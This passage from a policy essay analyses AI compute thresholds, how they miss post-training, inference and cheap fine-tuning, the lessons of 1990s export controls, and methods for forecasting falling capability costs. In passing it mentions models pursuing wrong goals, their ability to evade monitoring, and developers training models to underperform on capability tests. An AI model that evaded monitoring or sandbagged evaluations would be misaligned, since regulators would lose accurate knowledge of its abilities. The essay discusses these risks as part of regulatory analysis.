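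Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

The link between loss and capability may also be changing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites an estimate by METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in measured capability. The article also notes that companies measure loss on different text, so a limit that applied to all of them would first require a shared test. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and would let independent evaluators see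 a company's internal work.

### Compute that the thresholds miss

When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation. The EU Act's preamble says the total should include such work, and SB 53 also counts later training. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. In the cases they knew, it took at most about 14% as much, except for one small robotics model. Their argument was reasonable then but no longer fits models that get much of their ability from later training.

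Thresholds on training compute don't count inference compute, which is used to run the finished model. Users can get much better results by letting a model run for longer, as AISI's hacking tests showed. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by five to 20. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while its official training compute would barely change.

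Lawmakers could also limit the compute used for inference, but the amounts involved are small. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs 2 × 10^20 FLOP to write a billion tokens, which is one fifty-thousandth of the EU threshold. Many businesses use that much, so Puri's comparison with legitimate work applies here too. Monitoring only very large amounts of inference would be more practical, and would still catch anyone who needed a large cluster to get a dangerous result.

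Reuse of finished models is a bigger gap for misuse. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Restoring the biological knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out of a model took about 0.06% of the model's original training compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered part of this gap by including models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

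### Repairs and what they cost

One fix is for the law to lower the threshold each year by an estimate of g. Another, which Kumar and Manning examine, is to define the threshold relative to the frontier, for example as a tenth of the largest training run so far. The threshold would fall over time under the first rule but rise under the second as the largest run grows. The next table shows how long each rule would cover a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, if the largest run also takes 10^26 FLOP today and grows fourfold a year.

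| Rule | Years covered if g = 3 | Years covered if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stays at 10^25 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Threshold is a tenth of the largest run | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Threshold starts at 10^25 and falls threefold a year | no end | 1.9 |

The relative rule gives a regulator a steady workload of about 15 new models a year, but it stops covering models with any given capability sooner than the other rules do, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for that capability falls. It suits a government that wants early notice of new abilities, but is a poor choice for tracking old ones as they spread. The regulator must also know the size of the largest training run, which outsiders can badly misjudge, as Kaplan's disclosure showed.

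Lowering a threshold every year keeps a capability covered for longer, but the threshold soon covers people with modest budgets too. If the 10^25 threshold were divided by three every year, it would be about 4 × 10^22 after five years. A run of that size costs about $85,000 today and would cost around $15,000 in five years if computing power per dollar keeps rising 41% a year. In Kumar and Manning's projections, each tenfold step down from the frontier adds roughly 15 notable models a year. The gap between the threshold and the frontier would widen by more than five such steps over the five years, so the threshold would cover about 80 more notable models a year, plus the many small ones their database leaves out. If lawmakers set g too low, the compute needed for the capability would still drop below the threshold, as the last column shows.

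Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index of several measures in place of compute alone. A percentile puts the same share of models under scrutiny each year, however dangerous they are. An index is harder to manipulate than a single number, but somebody has to decide how much each measure counts, and developers can tune their models to the tests it includes.

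Capability tests measure what a regulator cares about, so they avoid the problem of falling requirements. But they are slow and expensive, and can be run only after a model is trained. Their results depend on how much effort and how many tokens the testers allow, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them. Testing every small model is impossible, so a regulator still needs a cheap way to choose which ones to test. A compute threshold can serve as this first filter, as Heim and Koessler describe. A fairly low threshold would require only a short notification, and models that do well on dangerous tasks would face heavier duties.

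Limits based on company size, like California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, are easy to check and address much of Sacks's objection. But revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a developer's models are. A young company with plenty of investment and few customers could train and publish a model as capable as a large rival's, and a specialised biology group may have no revenue at all. There will be more developers like these as training becomes more efficient.

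### Export limits on computers in the 1990s

The United States has tried to maintain a computing limit before. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries, with speed measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued that such a limit is useful only if it is above the speed of machines that sell too widely for governments to track and below the speed that important military work requires. They judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that the uncontrollable level would reach about 7,000 by 1997.

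The US government raised the limits repeatedly as ordinary computers passed them. From early 1998, American companies had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under the controls. Presidents Clinton and Bush announced increases to 6,500 MTOPS that year, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The 2002 limit was 95 times the 1998 one, a rise of just over threefold a year. A 1998 follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer examined a further difficulty. Buyers could add processors to a machine later or link cheap computers into a cluster, so a machine's speed when sold was a less and less reliable guide to the buyer's eventual computing power.

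Applied to AI, the lower level is the compute that someone can rent without attracting attention, and the upper one is the compute a dangerous capability needs. In the 1990s the gap closed mainly from below, as hardware improved. For AI it closes from both sides, because better methods also reduce what the capability needs. Suppose the capability takes 10^25 FLOP and $100,000 of rented computing, about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, goes unnoticed. The gap is 200-fold. With hardware improving 41% a year, it closes in

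ln(200) / ln(1.41 × g)

years, or 3.7 if g is 3 and two if g is 10.

Unlike export controls, which withheld machines from foreign buyers, today's training thresholds mostly require disclosure and testing at home. Raising an export limit did little harm if the newly permitted machines were already available everywhere, but raising a training threshold because runs of that size have become common could exempt models more dangerous than those it originally covered.

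### Whether a limit that only delays is worth having

Some researchers want thresholds to do more than trigger duties. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI argued that governments should preserve the option of forbidding training above a set amount of compute. Governments would need to gather AI chips into monitored data centres, verify that rivals do the same and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett lists many ways to lose this option, including chip smuggling and training spread across small clusters, and considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments probably could not control such training through compute.

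The lifetime formula gives a rough date for that extreme case. A card that sustains 10^14 operations a second completes about 3 × 10^21 in a year. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would come within the card's reach after about seven years if g is 3, or three and a half if g is 10. Limited memory and the smaller gains at small scale would probably make the date later.

Barnett argues that the decisive loss comes earlier, when somebody trains a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, and no one can prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should begin with less demanding steps that keep the option open, such as tracking chips and keeping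 chip production concentrated.

A limit that eventually fails can still be useful, because defenders can study a capability during the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe, before poorer groups have it. Open models now match frontier models at hacking after roughly four to seven months, so even one extra year would give software companies far more time to repair their products. The disagreement with Barnett is therefore mostly about the kind of harm, since extra time helps much more against flaws that somebody can repair than against a model that could cause a catastrophe whenever it appeared.

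Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that companies held back by a limit on pre-training could use the time to find better training methods. If they applied these methods as soon as the limit ended, part of the postponed progress would arrive at once. Barnett proposes restricting that research too, but compliance would be far harder to verify than the size of a training run, and the restriction would also delay harmless work.

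## Recording and projecting a requirement

Whether a delay is worth having depends on how long it lasts, and estimating that requires projecting a requirement forward. The cases so far provide less data for a projection than readers might expect from their headline figures. The table gives a yearly factor only for cases where the outcome stayed roughly the same for more than a year.

| Input | Outcome held fixed | First value | Latest value | Yearly fall | Quality of evidence |
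|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for training | 93% accuracy on ImageNet | $1,112.60 (2017) | $4.59 (2021) | 3.9-fold | strong: one public test |
| Money for training | a model as able as GPT-2 | $43,000 (2019) | $40 (March 2026) | 2.7-fold | good: published runs, but the test changed |
| Price of running a model | a set score on GPQA Diamond | – | – | 5.3-fold | fair: fitted to prices from 2024 and 2025 |
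| Model size | 60% on GPQA Diamond | 33 billion parameters (January 2025) | 4.2 billion (August 2025) | – | fair: seven months, slower on a broader test |
| Speech from the target | a cloned voice | 24.6 hours (2017) | 3 seconds (2023 and 2026) | – | weak: quality varied, input at its floor |
| Photographs of the target | a fake of a real person | about 200 (2018) | 1 (since 2019) | – | weak: results varied, input at its floor |
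| Months behind closed models | hacking tests | 6 to 10 (2025) | 4 to 7 (2026) | – | fair: one institute, few models |
| Money per attack | a working exploit for Firefox | $1,000 (autumn 2026) | – | – | one date, set-up excluded |
| Skill | novices finishing laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (2025) | – | – | one trial, too small |
| Further training data | restoring filtered biology knowledge | 305 million tokens (2025) | – | – | one date |

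Three of the ten rows have a yearly factor, and all three describe harmless benchmarks. For most of the harmful outcomes, researchers have measured the requirement only once, or the input was already at its minimum. Someone forecasting misuse today therefore has to use a rate from a harmless benchmark and assume that it also applies to the harmful outcome.

### Keeping the record

A forecaster who wants a trend for a harmful outcome could keep a record like this:

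1. Write down the outcome and the actor before looking for cases. "A clone that half of listeners accept in a 30-second phone call, made by someone who has never programmed" is specific enough to test again next year.
2. Record every input to an attempt together, including the finished models it started from. An attempt that halves the data but triples the computing is no progress for someone short of computing.
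3. Keep only the cheapest success to date for each kind of actor.
4. Log failures and what they cost. If a method fails at $500 and works at $1,000, the requirement for that method probably lies between the two.
5. Date each success by when the actor could have obtained the tools. For GLM-5.3, that is the release of the weights, two weeks after the announcement.
6. Repeat the same test on each new generation of models, and on some old ones, so that a change of testers doesn't look like progress.

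The cost of the cheapest success to date falls as more people try, even if nothing improves. Suppose each working attempt costs a random amount between $0 and $100. The cheapest of four attempts will cost $20 on average, and the cheapest of 19 will cost $5. A burst of public interest can look like a fourfold improvement, so the record should include the number of attempts.

### Fitting a rate

If a requirement R falls by the same factor every year, its logarithm falls along a straight line:

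ln R(t) = a − b·t

Here t is time in years. The usual method, least squares, finds the a and b that bring the line closest to the recorded points. The requirement then falls by a factor of e^b a year and halves every ln(2) / b years.

The five published costs of a GPT-2 run, from $43,000 in early 2019 to $40 in March 2026, give b = 0.89 if the 2024 run is dated to the middle of that year. At that rate, the cost falls 2.4-fold a year, halving about every nine months. Without the 2019 figure, it falls 4.3-fold a year, halving in under six months. The cost would fall from $40 to $10 by October 2027 at the slower rate and by February 2027 at the faster one.

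### Why the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far off projections of this kind are. They used cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. For each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from the previous five yearly changes, then compared 6,391 such forecasts with the actual costs.

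They model cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't cancel the shock. A forecast should therefore start from the latest value and not from the fitted line. After m yearly changes, the typical error in the logarithm τ years ahead is

error = K · √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The τ inside the root stands for shocks that have yet to happen, and no amount of past data removes it. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate, and it becomes the larger part once a forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back.

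Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. In their data K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm. Under the random-walk model only the first and last points determine the average rate, which for GPT-2 gives 0.98, or 2.7-fold a year, and a K of about 0.77. Treating the record as seven yearly changes gives these ranges:

| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall | 80% range |
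|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | none to 8-fold |
| 3 | 19-fold | 2.5- to 150-fold |
| 5 | 140-fold | 8- to 2,400-fold |

These ranges are probably too narrow. Years of fast progress tend to follow one another, and the squared errors in the real data were about twice what a formula that ignores this pattern predicts. The fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, got only about 2.3 times cheaper a year, so the tenfold rates that some researchers estimate for AI are far faster than any Farmer and Lafond tested.

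If a time trend and an experience curve give similar forecasts, that is weak evidence that either is right. An experience curve relates a product's cost to how much of it manufacturers have made in total. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that they usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Biases in the record

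Some methods that need less data, compute or skill are never recorded, because a fraudster has no reason to publish one and a company may keep one for itself. The recorded requirement is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and forecasts based on it tend to give dates that are too late.

Publicity has a less predictable effect. People announce the record run but not the experiments before it, so the requirement looks lower than it would be for a newcomer. They also tend to track inputs whose requirements are already known to be falling. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not reliably fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. This made sense for their purpose, but their formula therefore describes only technologies already known to be improving. A list of AI requirements drawn from news stories has the same bias, and it doesn't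 show how many cases were left out.

Tests also measure improvement less well as models approach full marks, which makes progress seem to slow. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks for measuring time horizons from 170 to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, to 31. This reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and the trend still depends somewhat on which tasks are included. The amount of an input needed can also become too small to fall much further, as with the three-second voice sample, and a fitted line will then go on predicting falls that can't happen.

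### A retrospective forecast for hacking

By AISI's estimate, open-weight models match closed ones after four to seven months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so the forecast was for an open-weight match between 7 August and 7 November. GLM-5.3 was released in August and scored close to Mythos Preview on tests of writing exploits, so the forecast was right on those tests.

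AISI had published the lag in July but declined to predict when open models would match Mythos Preview. This caution was reasonable, because the lag was based on a period of fairly steady progress but Mythos Preview was a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that it was a larger kind of model, trained with more compute than the trend implied, though its author found no reliable compute figures. Developers with less compute might have taken much longer to match such a jump.

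Whether the forecast succeeded also depends on which test is used. On Barry's broader index, GLM-5.3 only matched closed models that predate Mythos Preview, so anyone who picks the test after seeing the results can report either success or failure.

Even a clear hit would be weak evidence for the lag. Suppose one forecaster trusts the lag and gives the three-month window an 80% chance, while another thinks any lag between two and 12 months is equally likely and gives the window a 30% chance. A hit is 2.7 times as likely if the first forecaster is right, so someone who started at 50% confidence in each should end up about 73% confident in the first.

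Ten forecasts would be much more informative, provided the forecaster set the tests in advance. If the 80% ranges are well calibrated, about eight of the ten should contain the true value. A forecaster whose ranges contain it only half the time would still get eight or more right about one time in 18.

### Scoring the CNAS forecast

An older forecast is in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Scharre estimated that, on the trends of the time, the cost of training a model of any given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, which is about fourfold a year, or a halving every six months.

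Scharre's five-year projection runs to March 2029, so it can only be scored provisionally. The cost of a GPT-2 run fell about 17-fold between mid-2024 and March 2026, while Scharre's rate would have given about tenfold. For larger models, the score depends on which estimate of efficiency is right. If compute needs fall tenfold a year, which is the guess in the Epoch AI review, and hardware also improves at its usual rate, a 1,000-fold fall in cost takes 2.6 years and is already complete. At the slow rate that Gundlach measured for small models trained on fixed data, it takes 8.5 years. Scharre's figure is between the two, close to what the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies. Costs seem to fall faster than Scharre projected for a well-funded company that can copy others, and more slowly for someone who trains a small model from scratch.

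Scharre also expected developers who couldn't get better chips to match leading models two to three years late, provided that algorithmic improvements stayed widely available. If Chinese companies count as such developers, the predicted lag was much too long, since CAISI placed GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall. Distillation would shorten the lag, as would any restricted chips that reached those companies, so a forecast of what an actor can train alone is a poor guide to when that actor will have the capability.

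### When the rate itself changes

Scharre's projection assumes that the trends of 2024 continue, but they have not been steady. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's time horizons began to lengthen about 40% faster in October 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Since the first of these appeared, the top of the index has risen 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning training, according to Epoch AI. A projection at the old rate would have put a 14-point gain 28 months away, but it took about 12.

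Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such breaks by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checking how well each curve predicted the next six months, then adding a data point and repeating. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress jumped to a new steady rate or is still speeding up. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to voice cloning or laboratory advice.

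A further acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers gave 1.4. The benchmarks were also close to saturation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

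A doubled pace could more than double the yearly fall in requirements. In the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k) a year, where Δb is the yearly gain from better methods. Doubling Δb squares that factor, so a sixfold fall becomes a 36-fold one. Nobody has observed such a change, and methods that stay inside Anthropic don't help anyone else. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

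Researchers disagree about what caused the acceleration, and the projection depends on the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" as roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, plausibly caused by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. If each gain in speed leads to another, the pace will keep rising.

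The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have made the same change in training later. This would also explain why the speed-up is smaller when METR includes all developers, though METR offers other explanations, such as Anthropic tuning its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

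Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing used for experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains the final model. Tadepalli borrows a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

with labour including work done by AI. Doubling labour alone speeds progress up by 46%, while doubling both inputs speeds it up by 100%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing for them, and allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. On this account, future progress depends heavily on how much companies spend on experiments.

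The next table shows how much the dispute would matter for a requirement that now falls by a factor of four each year, if that decline sped up as much as progress at Anthropic has.

| What happens to the rate | Years to fall 1,000-fold | Years to fall a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at fourfold a year | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Its pace doubles once, to 16-fold a year | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Its pace keeps doubling every year | 2.2 | 3.0 |

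The time a requirement takes to fall 1,000-fold depends far more on whether the pace of decline doubles at all than on whether it keeps doubling. The cause of the acceleration becomes important for longer forecasts, where the random errors that Farmer and Lafond describe are also largest.

### From a date to a preparation window

A projected date is useful to defenders only if they compare it with how long their own work takes. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that keeping a capability scarce requires increasingly intrusive control as its cost falls. She would rather governments made good use of "adaptation buffers", her term for the periods between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

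Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, group the possible responses into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For voice-clone fraud, a cloning service could check that the speaker consents, a bank could call customers back before moving money, and an insurer could refund victims. These take different amounts of time to arrange, so a single capability can leave enough time for one response and too little for another. The spare time for any response is

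spare time = projected date − date of warning − time to respond

Suppose defenders need a month to recognise a new hacking ability, a month to agree on what to do and three months to deliver repairs. They finish two months early if open models follow seven months behind, but a month late if the lag is four months.

Defenders should usually plan for a date earlier than the most likely one, because being late tends to do more harm than being early. Take an attack that costs $100,000 today and would become a widespread problem at $1,000. If the cost falls fourfold each year, the central forecast is that it will reach $1,000 in 3.3 years. With seven years of past data and the noise implied by Farmer and Lafond's relation, there is at least a one-in-ten chance that it will do so within 1.8 years. A defence that takes two and a half years to build would be ready ten months early on the central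 forecast, but eight months late if the cost reached $1,000 in 1.8 years.

Faster progress by the leaders shortens the window only if open developers speed up too. If open models stay seven index points behind, the lag is six months when the frontier rises 14 points a year and three months when it rises 28. If open developers don't speed up, the gap in points widens and defenders may get more time, although the leaders' new capabilities also appear sooner.

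The window opens only when defenders learn of the capability, which may be well after a company's staff do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations while open models were still behind, so they could use much of the lag to prepare. Users of X had almost no window in the Grok episode, because its timing depended on a company's product release rather than any technical requirement.
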